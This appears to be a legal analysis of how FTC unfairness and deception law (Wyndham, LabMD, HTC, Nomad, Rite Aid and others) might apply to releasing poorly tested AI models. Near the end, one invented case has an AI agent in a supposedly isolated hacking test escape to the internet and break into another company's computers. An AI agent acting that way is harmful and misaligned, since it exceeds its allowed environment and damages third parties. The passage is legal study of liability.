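The judges treated the FTC's 2007 guide and earlier complaints as further support for a conclusion they had already reached. They agreed with Wyndham that the guide could not by itself have provided ascertainable certainty. But the guide advised against many of the practices alleged in the case, and the judges thought the views of the agency in charge of the statute could have helped Wyndham see the risk.

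Wyndham objected that the FTC's complaints listed several faults that were unlawful "taken together", without identifying the decisive ones. The judges answered that such a list can still alert a company that it might be liable. They also noted that the allegations against Wyndham closely matched those in the CardSystems complaint. This answer is convincing for a company with every fault on an earlier list, but it gives less guidance to a company with only one or two.

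### What the courts left undecided

The Third Circuit assumed, without ruling, that Wyndham's security was unfair for the purposes of the notice question. It left "for another day" whether the alleged practices failed the cost-benefit test. It also declined to consider whether the FTC had described its unfairness claim in enough detail, because that was not one of the two questions it had agreed to hear. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2015) reported that the Third Circuit had found the allegations of substantial injury sufficient, but only Judge Salas had ruled on that.

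The judges also did not know what remedy the district court might impose. They noted that courts may require clearer notice when a civil law carries penalties similar to criminal ones. A company facing large fines could cite this point to argue for a stricter notice test than the court applied to Wyndham.

These questions never went to trial. The two sides filed a settlement on December 9, 2015, after the FTC's commissioners approved it 4–0. The court entered it as an order two days later, according to Lathrop GPM's *Hotel Company and FTC Enter Into Stipulated Order for Injunction*. Wyndham did not admit breaking the law, and the order did not require it to pay a fine or compensate customers.

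The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Stipulated Order for Injunction* (2015) required Wyndham's hotel subsidiary, for up to 20 years, to maintain a security program for payment card data and hire an independent assessor to check it every year. The assessor had to use the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a detailed set of requirements from the card industry, or a comparable standard that the FTC approved. The assessor also had to certify that the subsidiary treated each hotel's network as untrusted unless that network had passed an assessment. After any breach involving more than 10,000 card numbers, the subsidiary had to obtain a forensic report within 180 days and then give it to the FTC.

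In return, Wyndham got some of the certainty it had wanted. If the assessor certified full compliance with the card standard, the order treated the subsidiary's security program as adequate for up to a year. The subsidiary lost this protection for any practice that it had misrepresented to the assessor or had significantly changed without a new certification. The FTC could offer this protection because the card industry had already written a standard, and an outsider could check whether a company met it.

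### Does Loper Bright weaken the ruling?

The U.S. Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled the Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still learn from the agency's view, especially if it dates from around the time the statute was passed and has stayed consistent, but it does not bind them.

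*Loper Bright* does little to weaken the Wyndham ruling. Because of Wyndham's own arguments, the Third Circuit had interpreted Section 5 without deferring to the FTC, as *Loper Bright* now requires. The Supreme Court also said it was not calling into question earlier cases that did rely on *Chevron*. However, the ruling binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands, so courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

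*Loper Bright* matters more for questions that the Third Circuit did not answer. According to *Stay Inside the Lines*, an article on the decision's consequences for consumer protection, the FTC will have to persuade courts that its interpretation is the best one, not merely a reasonable one. Public Citizen's *How much deference must courts give federal consumer protection agency determinations* (2024), a blog post written the day after the decision, is more optimistic about the agency's position. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion on purpose, for example by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The post argues that "unfair" is such a word, since Congress deliberately left it undefined in 1914. On this reading, a court would have to uphold the FTC's decision if the agency had met the conditions in § 45(n) and had not acted arbitrarily.

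The history supports this argument, but the three conditions in § 45(n) limit it. Under *Loper Bright*, courts set the boundaries of any discretion an agency has, so they would probably decide for themselves what "likely" or "substantial" means. The FTC has a better claim to some latitude when it applies those words to particular facts.

That latitude could also make it harder for the FTC to show fair notice. The Third Circuit applied the lenient test because it was interpreting the statute itself. If a court instead let the FTC choose among several reasonable meanings of "unfair", a company could argue that it was entitled to know with ascertainable certainty which meaning the agency had chosen.

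## Why did the FTC lose to LabMD, and what did that change?

LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, fought the FTC instead of settling. On June 6, 2018, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the FTC's order requiring LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security program. Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, called this requirement "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" that no court could enforce. The judges did not decide whether LabMD's security had been unfair, so the case left open whether exposing patients' records is an injury when nobody can show that the records were misused.

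### A file on a billing manager's computer

LabMD held personal information on more than 750,000 people. In 2005 its billing manager apparently installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, against company policy. LimeWire let strangers on the same network search any folder a user had marked for sharing, and she had marked "My Documents". From mid-2007 to May 2008 that folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 patients. Between two and five million people were logged in to the network at any given time.

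Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008. It made money by finding leaked files and selling its services to the companies responsible. It falsely told LabMD that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD removed LimeWire but did not hire Tiversa, and Tiversa then reported LabMD to the FTC. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), an early ruling in the appeal, Tiversa's chief executive told an employee to put LabMD at the top of a list of companies with breaches, which included none of Tiversa's clients.

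The FTC began investigating in 2010 and issued a complaint in August 2013. The complaint listed seven failings that, "taken together", made LabMD's security unreasonable. For example, LabMD had not trained its employees adequately, and some of its computers ran operating systems that the maker no longer supported. It also had not hired anyone to try breaking into its network, a test that cost as little as $450, according to the FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017). LabMD stopped testing samples in January 2014 and blamed the cost of the case. The FTC replied that the company had been highly profitable and that its lawyers had worked for free.

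Tiversa's chief executive had testified that the file had spread to other places on the internet. A former employee contradicted him during the hearing, which ran from May 2014 to July 2015, and the FTC's lawyers stopped relying on the chief executive's account. The only proven download was by Tiversa itself, which had also given a copy to a Dartmouth College professor for research.

D. Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in November 2015. The commissioners, who had issued the complaint and refused two requests by LabMD to end the case early, unanimously reversed him in July 2016. The blog post *FTC reverses ALJ in LabMD case, finds for itself* (Dissent, 2016) introduced the news with "From the no-surprise dept." Chappell had suggested that the commissioners' involvement raised questions of fairness, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *ALJ Dismisses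 FTC’s LabMD Complaint* (2015). The commissioners answered that courts had repeatedly allowed one agency to investigate, prosecute and judge.

### Does exposure count as injury?

Under § 45(n), the FTC had to show that LabMD's security caused substantial injury or was likely to cause it. Chappell found that it had shown neither. He wrote that the FTC's lawyers had proved at best "the 'possibility' of harm", not its probability. Years had gone by without an identified victim. He thought the leak was unlikely to cause even embarrassment, and that embarrassment without tangible injury would not be enough.

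The FTC's lawyers also argued that all 750,000 people were likely to suffer identity theft because LabMD's network was open to a future breach. Chappell rejected this because nobody had measured the risk. His reasoning would make it hard to bring a case about weak security before anything had gone wrong.

The one possible sign of misuse came in 2012, when police in California found LabMD documents on about 600 patients with people who later pleaded no contest to identity theft charges. But the FTC's lawyers could not show that the documents had come from LabMD's computers, and the commissioners did not base their finding of unfairness on them.

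The commissioners relied on the 1,718-page file. They held that disclosing medical information is a substantial injury in itself, even if the patient loses no money and never finds out. On appeal, the FTC compared the leak to trespass, for which an owner can sue without showing damage. Courts have long treated the exposure of private facts similarly. The 1980 policy statement said emotional harm "ordinarily" does not count, but the FTC argued that a loss of privacy is different because it does not depend on how the victim feels.

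The commissioners also held, as a separate ground, that leaving the file open to millions of people for eleven months was likely to cause injury such as identity theft. They reasoned that even a one-in-a-million chance of a download would have led to many downloads over weeks or months. If each of two million users had that chance every day, the expected number of downloads over eleven months would be about 660. With a chance of one in a billion, the expected number would be less than one. The argument therefore depends on a probability that nobody knew, and a download does not always lead to identity theft. LabMD made the true probability harder to find by later destroying the computer's hard drive. It also never told the patients, who might otherwise have noticed and reported fraud.

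The commissioners called the likelihood of harm "high", but added that a low likelihood could be enough if the possible injury was large. LabMD challenged this reading on appeal and asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the order in the meantime. By then it had less than $5,000 in cash, and postage for notifying the patients would have cost more than $4,000.

Three Eleventh Circuit judges granted the request in November 2016. They doubted that § 45(n) covered intangible harm of this kind, citing a 1993 Senate report which said that emotional impact alone should not make an injury unfair. They were firmer about the meaning of "likely". They consulted the same dictionaries as the commissioners and wrote that the word does not "include something that has a low likelihood", and that it is not reasonable to read it otherwise.

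These readings can rank the same security faults differently. Suppose one fault creates a 2% chance each year that hackers will steal $50 million from a company's customers, and another creates an 80% chance that they will steal $500,000. The expected losses are $1 million and $400,000 a year. The commissioners in effect multiplied likelihood by size, so they would consider the 2% fault more serious. The judges would first ask whether each theft was likely, and the 2% fault might fail that test however large the loss. The difference matters most for rare disasters, including some that AI developers test for.

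The FTC's best support for its reading of "likely" comes from cases decided before Congress enacted § 45(n). In *International Harvester*, it had found a failure to warn unfair although very few tractors had caused accidents. LabMD pointed out that those injuries had already happened, so the FTC had not needed to predict any. In a 1973 case against Philip Morris, the FTC objected to razor blades distributed with newspapers although no child had yet been hurt, but the case settled. The FTC also cited the Third Circuit, which had mentioned "the probability and expected size" of harms in *Wyndham*. That phrase described the cost-benefit test as a whole, and Wyndham's customers had already suffered fraud, so the court did not need to decide how small a chance could count as "likely".

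Part of the disagreement may come from whether one considers the risk to a particular customer or to all customers together. A fault that injures one customer in 100,000 is unlikely to hurt any particular customer, but a company with a million customers should expect about ten injuries. Section 45(n) refers to injury to "consumers", which allows the FTC to count them all. This would help the FTC in a case like *International Harvester*, but not in one about a single event that would hurt everyone at once but will probably never happen.

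The 2016 ruling is weak authority, because LabMD only had to raise a serious legal question to get the FTC's order against it suspended. Different judges decided the full appeal in 2018 and did not return to the subject. Still, the 2016 judges thought the FTC's interpretation probably went too far, even though they expected to defer to any reasonable one. After *Loper Bright*, the FTC could not count on that deference.

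### Why the court threw out the order

In the 2018 decision, Tjoflat wrote that a practice must injure consumers and also be unfair under "a well-established legal standard", which could come from a statute, the common law or the Constitution. The commissioners had not said which law they were relying on. The judges concluded that it must be the common law of negligence, under which people can be liable for harm they cause by carelessness. They then assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security was unfair and turned to the FTC's order.

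At the time, a company that violated an FTC order could be fined up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day that a violation continued. A company that disobeys a similar order from a court can be held in contempt. Because the penalties are severe, both kinds of order have to say clearly what the company must do or stop doing. Tjoflat wrote that the FTC's order against LabMD "contains no prohibitions".

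He explained the problem by imagining a hearing. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, x, and is therefore not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot tell who is right. The FTC loses because it has to prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence.

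If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, he would be adding x to the order after the fact. The FTC could then come back and ask for y, then z. Tjoflat thought this would turn the FTC into LabMD's chief executive and the court into its operating officer.

Tjoflat wrote that if the complaint had dealt only with LimeWire, the FTC might have obtained an enforceable order to keep employees from installing unauthorized programs. But the commissioners thought LimeWire was a symptom of poor training and monitoring, which had let it run unnoticed for about three years. They wanted to correct those failures, and an order about unauthorized programs would not have done so.

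### Was the ruling right?

The new condition about legal standards fits poorly with § 45(n), which lets the FTC consider public policy only as supporting evidence. Tjoflat called the statute's wording on this point ambiguous and read it as allowing a separate requirement. He took that requirement from the 1980 policy statement, which said that any policy the FTC relies on should be clear and well established. But the same statement said that unjustified consumer injury can be enough by itself to make a practice unfair.

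An earlier Eleventh Circuit decision also points the other way, upholding the FTC's ruling against the pest-control company Orkin in 1988 and treating the three-part injury test as the definition of unfairness. Tjoflat's opinion does not discuss that case, but the two decisions can be reconciled because Orkin had broken its contracts, and breach of contract is a well-established legal wrong.

How much the condition would limit the FTC depends on how strictly later judges apply it. Negligence covers much careless business conduct, and Tjoflat supplied it here on his own initiative. But the definition he quoted requires an actual invasion of someone's interests, while § 45(n) also covers practices that are only likely to cause injury. A company that had created a risk but not yet hurt anyone could argue that it had broken no established law. Later courts could also ignore the condition, because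 the judges did not need it to reach their result. *Policing Cyberspace*, a comment in the Boston College Law Review, describes the court's treatment of the FTC's powers as brief and dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts.

Lawyers immediately disagreed about what the ruling meant. Manne, Hurwitz and Stout (2018) compared it to a Rorschach test in *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details*. Berin Szóka welcomed it as an overdue rebuke to the FTC. Neil Chilson worried that the judges were bringing public policy back into the unfairness test after Congress had reduced its role. Solove and Hartzog called the decision "quite narrow", pointing out on the blog TeachPrivacy that the judges had objected to this particular order, not to the use of negligence to find a practice unfair.

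Their reading explains why the ruling does not contradict Wyndham. The Third Circuit asked whether a company could foresee that a court might find its security unfair, while the Eleventh Circuit asked whether a company under an order could tell what would get it fined. A standard can be clear enough for a lawsuit but too vague for an order, because the consequences differ. The FTC had made nearly the same point while defending its finding against LabMD. It argued in its brief that companies are entitled to very precise notice only when they face monetary penalties, and that a first violation of Section 5 carries none. But violating the order would have carried them, so the FTC's argument helped LabMD on the question that decided the case.

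One objection is that courts routinely apply reasonableness standards. Juries in negligence cases decide whether drivers and doctors took reasonable care, antitrust judges use a "rule of reason", and utilities must charge "just and reasonable" rates. The FTC cited all three standards and said that nobody thinks a negligence verdict violates due process.

The law and economics center ICLE argues that the FTC's reasonableness standard resembles negligence law only superficially, and in effect makes any company that collects personal data strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. This goes too far, because the commissioners found that LabMD could have prevented the leak with free or cheap tools, and the FTC has said that a breach alone does not prove a violation.

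A better reply is that a negligence trial judges past conduct, while an order tells a company how to behave in future. Injured people sue for compensation, and they usually have to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. The federal rules of procedure require a court order to describe the required acts "in reasonable detail", so that nobody is punished for guessing wrong about what it means. An order to "drive carefully" would only repeat an existing legal duty and add a penalty for breaching it.

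This reply works for close cases such as Tjoflat's dispute over x, but less well for a company that does almost nothing. The order's five detailed requirements followed the FTC's usual settlement terms, and the first was to put an employee in charge of security. Tjoflat called them "equally vague", but a judge could easily check whether LabMD had met that one. He also assumed that the two experts would be equally convincing. Judges often find one expert more persuasive, and few experts would defend a network with no safeguards. The court could have enforced the clear parts of the order and refused to punish LabMD over anything competent experts disagreed about.

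The commissioners had argued that the order's loose wording benefited LabMD. In the FTC's *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.’s Application for Stay of Final Order*, they explained that a reasonableness standard would require far less security of a defunct laboratory with one disconnected computer than of a working one. They added that numerous consent orders since BJ's Wholesale in 2005 had contained identical core provisions. That became a problem in June 2018, when a federal appeals court declared the FTC's standard wording unenforceable.

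### How the FTC rewrote its orders

The FTC held a hearing on its data-security orders in December 2018 and changed them the next year. Andrew Smith, who ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). He wrote that stronger orders had been a priority since he arrived, and that the agency had also been "mindful" of the LabMD decision. The changes appeared in seven orders from 2019, against companies as different as the credit bureau Equifax, the router maker D-Link and the children's online game company i-Dressup.

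The new orders required specific safeguards that matched the faults alleged in each complaint, such as yearly employee training, limits on who could see data, monitoring for security incidents, a system for installing software updates, and encryption. A judge can check whether a company has complied without choosing between two views of what counts as reasonable security.

The FTC also tightened its control of the outside assessors who inspect a company's program. Assessors now had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling, employee interviews and document reviews. They had to keep their papers and could not withhold them from the FTC by claiming certain legal privileges. The agency also gained the power to reapprove each assessor every two years, so it could make a company replace one who did poor work.

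The third change required the company to present its written security program to its board every year and a senior officer to certify its compliance to the FTC annually. Smith expected this to make executives gather detailed information before they certified. He cited a study that linked having a technology executive in top management to a 35% lower probability of reported breaches, though companies that promote such executives may differ from others in many other ways.

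These changes fixed only part of what the Eleventh Circuit had criticized. The orders still required a comprehensive security program as well as the specific safeguards, and a dispute over whether a program was good enough could still leave a court with the two disagreeing experts Tjoflat had described. None of the companies was asking a court to strike down the general requirement, because they had agreed to the new terms in settlements. Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) criticized the new orders in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*. Meal had been LabMD's lawyer on appeal. Sperry (2020) argued that after LabMD the FTC needed to reconsider how it develops and supports its claims, not just how it words its orders.

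Specific orders also go out of date, and an order on AI testing would too. In its 2013 complaint, the FTC faulted LabMD for not requiring regular password changes, a practice the agency itself was questioning by 2016. The order against LabMD was to last until at least 2036. If it had listed the measures in the complaint, LabMD would have had to keep changing passwords or ask the FTC to amend the order. The FTC has 120 days to answer such a request.

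## Has the FTC already punished companies for failing to test a product?

The FTC has brought several cases against companies that sold or used a product without testing it properly. The companies nearly always settled, so judges have rarely ruled on such cases. The router maker D-Link fought its case for a while, and the judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim.

### Phones and routers

HTC America sold Android and Windows smartphones with its own programs installed, which owners could not remove. In its complaint, *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* (2013), the FTC alleged that HTC had failed to run assessments, audits, reviews or tests to find security weaknesses in its devices, had trained its engineers inadequately, and had no process for dealing with warnings from outside researchers.

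Android normally requires an app to get the owner's permission before recording sound. HTC's voice recorder had that permission, but it did not check whether other apps sending it commands had it too. A malicious app could therefore use the recorder to record sound without the owner's permission. Similar gaps let apps find a phone's location or send text messages to premium numbers at the owner's expense. The FTC counted about 18.3 million affected devices and said that a few lines of code would have closed the gaps.

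HTC also made a mistake that a routine check before release should catch. While building the software that fed a diagnostic tool, its developers switched on "debug code", which copied the tool's data into the phone's system log, to check whether it was working. HTC did not switch the code off before selling the phones, so other apps that could read the log had access to private information, including incoming text messages. HTC also sometimes received customers' locations in error reports, even when the customer had left the "Add location data" box unchecked.

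The FTC alleged that HTC's poor security was an unfair practice. It did not allege that anyone had exploited these weaknesses on an HTC phone, but argued that customers were "at risk of financial and physical injury" and pointed out that criminals were already writing Android programs that recorded calls, tracked people and ran up phone bills. It also brought two deception claims, one about user manuals that described Android's permission system as if it worked normally, and one about the location box.

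HTC settled. The final order, *In the Matter of HTC America, Inc* (2013), gave the company 30 days to release fixes. It also required the usual 20 years of outside assessments and a security program that included "reasonable and appropriate software security testing techniques". HTC did not have to pay anything. The order did not make HTC responsible for weaknesses in other companies' software unless HTC had caused them by modifying or integrating that software.

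The FTC was more specific about testing in its 2016 case against ASUS, a Taiwanese company whose routers had security flaws that the FTC said put hundreds of thousands of consumers' home networks at risk. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Computer Hardware Provider Over Allegedly Flawed Router*, the alleged failures included letting customers keep weak default passwords and not doing penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. This time the FTC could point to victims, because hackers had compromised more than 12,900 devices connected to ASUS routers in February 2014, as Hunton's *FTC Settles with Router Manufacturer over Software Security Flaws* reports. The FTC again pleaded both unfairness and deception.

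The final order against ASUS, *In the Matter of ASUSTeK Computer Inc*, listed penetration testing, code reviews and reviews of the security design as examples of suitable tests. After a product went on sale, ASUS also had to tell customers when an update was available, or when it knew of reasonable steps they could take to protect themselves from a flaw. Like HTC, ASUS paid nothing under its order, which lasts until at least 2036.

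### The judge who wanted an injury

In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link in a federal court in California over the security of its routers and internet-connected cameras. The agency alleged that D-Link had not taken reasonable steps to test its software for well-known flaws or to fix them. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against filing the complaint. On September 19, Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness claim and two of the five deception claims, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*.

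Donato objected that nobody seemed to have been hurt. The FTC alleged that D-Link put consumers at risk, but it did not identify any monetary loss or a "single incident" in which someone's sensitive data was exposed, according to an article on JD Supra. He called this a "mere possibility of injury" and contrasted the FTC's complaint with ones that had survived in other data-security cases, according to Inside Privacy's *District Court Dismisses Multiple Counts in FTC’s Complaint Against D-Link*.

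The more convincing reading of the ruling is that the FTC can sue before anyone is hurt but needs facts that make the injury likely, such as evidence that criminals are already attacking the same flaw in similar products. A rule that the FTC must always find a victim first would be hard to reconcile with the words "likely to cause" in § 45(n). The HTC complaint contained some evidence that injury was likely, but it might still have failed before Donato because it did not describe any attack on an HTC phone. The ASUS complaint would have had a much better chance.

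Donato let the FTC rewrite its claim and suggested how. He wrote that buying a device that is not reasonably secure would "likely be in the ballpark" of a substantial injury, if the FTC tied the unfairness claim to D-Link's statements about security. Hogan Lovells' *Court Trims FTC Complaint Asserting Deception and Unfairness Claims* quotes this part of the ruling. On this theory, the customer's loss is the overpayment. If a customer pays $150 for a router advertised as secure but would have paid only $100 without that claim, the customer has lost $50 even if nobody ever attacks the router. Across 100,000 such customers, the loss is $5 million. But the theory works best against a company that has promised security, so it does little to help in cases where the company made no such promise, which unfairness law is meant to cover.

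Three deception claims survived, and the two sides settled in 2019. Cause of Action Institute's *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*, published by the organization that defended the company, emphasizes that there was no finding of liability. Yet D-Link, which had already defeated the FTC's unfairness claim, agreed to test its products for vulnerabilities before releasing them. The FTC could obtain this requirement because an order in a deception case can do more than prohibit false statements.

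### Rushed code at a cryptocurrency company

The FTC's 2025 case against Illusory Systems, which did business as Nomad, is the closest to a dispute over a rushed release. Nomad ran a "bridge" that let people move cryptocurrency between blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns what. When a user sent assets to the bridge, it locked them up and issued an equivalent amount on the other blockchain. Programs handled these transfers automatically, so an error in the code could expose everyone's deposits at once.

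According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, Nomad installed new code in June 2022 in response to a security audit. The update conflicted with an existing setting, and the bridge stopped properly checking whether requests were genuine. Hackers found the flaw on August 1. Others copied the method, and within hours they had taken about $186 million, almost everything in the bridge. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but its users lost more than $100 million.

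According to the FTC, Nomad had mostly tested "happy-path" scenarios, in which it sent the program a valid request and confirmed that the program accepted it. It had not checked whether the program would reject certain invalid requests. The FTC considered invalid requests reasonably foreseeable and wrote that adequate testing before release was a widely accepted coding practice.

Months before the theft, a Nomad engineer told the chief executive that code had not been tested properly because of the rush to release it, and that an earlier serious flaw had reached users for the same reason. A potential business partner had also warned Nomad that upgrades were risky and could make funds unrecoverable. Meanwhile, the company quoted its chief executive on social media as saying "We're secure... period". When executives privately discussed whether to reimburse a user who had lost money through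 a bug, the chief operating officer agreed that they should not, because "there are no guarantees of safety".

Nomad also had no quick way to stop the theft. The company first heard of it from a social media user, and its lead engineers initially debated whether the screenshots were fake. An engineer on a plane then had to exchange pieces of code over chat with the manager on duty, and they shut down the bridge only after it was empty. A senior engineer had earlier proposed "circuit breakers" that would halt the system when something looked wrong, but Nomad had not built any.

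The FTC alleged that the poor development practices were unfair and the security claims were deceptive, but no judge considered the allegations. The proposed order, also titled *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, would require Nomad to adopt secure development and testing practices, undergo outside assessments for ten years and return the recovered money to its users. Nomad would also need a way to quickly pause or limit any system that allows irreversible actions, unless an executive swore that this was technically infeasible and explained why.

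The FTC says its commissioners voted 2–0 to accept the proposed Nomad settlement for public comment. One of them was Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case. His vote shows that he was willing to treat inadequate testing as unfair when consumers had already lost a lot of money.

Four industry groups, the Blockchain Association, DeFi Education Fund, Crypto Council for Innovation and Solana Policy Institute, asked the FTC to drop the unfairness claim in a joint comment, *In re: Illusory Systems* (2026). They argued that the FTC was using Section 5 to set engineering standards for a young industry while Congress was still debating its own rules. They denied that circuit breakers were a widely accepted norm. They wrote that many cryptocurrency systems deliberately give no one the power to halt transactions, because whoever holds that power can abuse it or lose it to a hacker. They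 also said the FTC had not weighed the benefits of this design, as § 45(n) requires. They took no position on the deception claim.

AI developers could make much the same argument, since their industry is also young and Congress is also considering rules for it. But the groups mostly criticized circuit breakers and said little about the missing tests. Their case against circuit breakers is also weaker than it appears, because the proposed order makes an exception for technical infeasibility, and the groups acknowledged in a footnote that many developers arrange a way to pause transactions without giving control to a central authority. Their complaint about costs and benefits is fairer. The FTC's complaint against Nomad stated that no benefits outweighed the injury and that the fixes were relatively cheap, but the agency did not show a calculation and, because Nomad settled, did not have to.

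### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

The other cases concern software with a particular mistake in it, but in 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case over a system that would have made some errors even if it had worked as designed. The drugstore chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to compare shoppers with pictures of people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the system found a match, it alerted employees. The FTC alleged that employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them, called the police and accused people of theft in front of others.

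Rite Aid began using the system without asking its suppliers how far they had tested its accuracy and without relying on any test results. The suppliers had expressly disclaimed the system's accuracy, according to Perkins Coie. Rite Aid also filled its database with tens of thousands of poor-quality images, some from security cameras and social media. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that the system produced thousands of false matches. Some were plainly implausible, such as matches between shoppers and suspects from thousands of miles away. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not regularly check the system's accuracy once it was in use or track how often it was wrong.

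A low error rate would not necessarily have made the system acceptable. Suppose it scans 100,000 innocent shoppers a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 100 false alerts. If it also correctly flags ten real suspects, about 91% of the 110 alerts employees receive point to an innocent person. The supplier could still truthfully call it 99.9% accurate on innocent shoppers. Rite Aid could have learned how often its alerts were wrong only by testing the system under conditions like those in its stores.

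The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. It described the system as a pilot program that ran in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether false accusations of this kind are a substantial injury under § 45(n), or whether Rite Aid had done too little testing.

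The FTC held Rite Aid responsible for a system that other companies had supplied, but it did not require HTC to fix flaws in other companies' software unless HTC had helped cause them. The difference makes sense because Rite Aid chose to use the system on its customers, who had no say. A business that builds a service on another company's AI model could likewise be held responsible for the model, particularly if the developer has warned that the model's output may be unreliable.

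### Claims about AI without tests to support them

The FTC has also brought deception cases against companies that made claims about AI products without adequate evidence. Four of them concern how well a product worked:

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | The company had not tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's |
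| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons in schools and flagged harmless items |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | The company did not have evidence to support the claim |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector recognized AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text |

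These companies all settled. DoNotPay paid $193,000, and Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC continued to bring similar cases in 2026. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

These cases require a company to have evidence for what it claims, so they don't show that the FTC already requires AI companies to test their products. Workado could have complied by improving its detector or by selling the same detector without the 98% figure. IntelliVision needed competent testing before it could advertise equal accuracy for men and women or for people of different skin tones, but it did not have to run those tests if it stopped advertising this.

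These cases could still affect how developers test, because customers often want to know how accurate or safe a model is, and a developer that publishes a figure has to be able to support it. The Workado case also suggests that the FTC may look for gaps between a company's evidence and its claims. According to the agency, Workado built its detector mainly with academic writing and then marketed it for much wider use. A developer that tests a chatbot in English and advertises it as safe worldwide would have a similar gap.

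### Chatbots, and how far the precedents go

The FTC came close to a major chatbot case in January 2025, when it announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over the risks and harms that Snapchat's My AI chatbot allegedly posed to young users. Ferguson dissented, warning that the case was heading for a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The FTC did not publish the complaint with its announcement, so other developers could not use it to learn what Snap had allegedly failed to test.

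The commission, under Ferguson, has since set aside its generative AI order against Rytr. It did so by a 2–0 vote in December 2025, having concluded that the alleged facts did not show a violation and that the order burdened innovation, according to Mondaq. It proposed the Nomad settlement that same month. The two decisions are consistent if the commission mainly cares about injuries that have already happened, since Nomad's users had lost their money and the case against Rytr rested on what its customers might do.

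The FTC has therefore imposed duties to test, but only through settlements, and mostly over flaws that engineers already knew how to find. HTC could have looked for a missing permission check, and Nomad could have sent its program an invalid request. In both cases, the right result and the fix were obvious in advance. Rite Aid's system is a better comparison for a generative model, because nobody could have removed all its errors and the company had to measure how often they occurred. But a tester would have known what to measure, since a match either identifies the right person or does not. A chatbot can fail in ways that its testers have not thought of, and none of these settlements specifies how hard a company has to look for such failures before releasing a product.

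## Would releasing a poorly tested model meet the legal test of unfairness?

The FTC's settlements over untested products leave open how a judge would apply § 45(n) to a generative model. The result would depend on what kind of harm the model did, and to whom. Consider three invented cases:

- A chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. They are not, and the user ends up in hospital.
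- A criminal uses a model to write thousands of messages that seem to come from a bank, and people who have never used the model lose their savings.
- A developer tests how well an AI agent can hack, in what it believes is an isolated environment. The environment has a connection to the internet, and the agent breaks into another company's computers.

In the chatbot and fraud cases, suppose the developer released its model after very little testing. In the agent case, which resembles several incidents in 2026, the developer was running a test when the harm occurred. Its mistake was assuming the test was isolated without checking, so the FTC would accuse it of weak safeguards rather than of skipping a test.

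### What counts as a substantial injury?

Physical harm to the chatbot's user fits the unfairness test easily. Rare harm can also qualify, as the tractor accidents did in *International Harvester*. If a chatbot had ten million users and put one in 100,000 of them in hospital, it would injure 100 people.

The FTC would have a weaker case if the chatbot only frightened its user or encouraged an unhealthy attachment. Under the FTC's 1980 statement, emotional harm does not usually make a practice unfair. The statement allows exceptions, but relying on one in a first chatbot case would be risky. The agency would have a stronger case if the distress led to self-harm, medical bills or lost income.

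In the fraud case, the injury is stolen money, the kind the FTC proves most often. The victims are not the developer's customers, but § 45(n) refers to injury to "consumers" and does not require them to have bought anything from the company. A federal appeals court accepted a similar injury in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi's website let people create and send checks, but the company did not properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts the checks drew on. Fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. The court held that a business can cause injury by contributing to someone else's scheme, if the injury is a predictable result.

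The agent's direct victim is a company. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers when someone cheats them, but a judge might hesitate to call a large technology firm a consumer because its engineers spent a week repairing servers. The FTC would have a stronger case if the agent had disrupted a service that ordinary people use, or had copied their personal data. If nobody misused the data, the two sides would argue, as they did over LabMD's leaked file, about whether the exposure alone counts as substantial injury.

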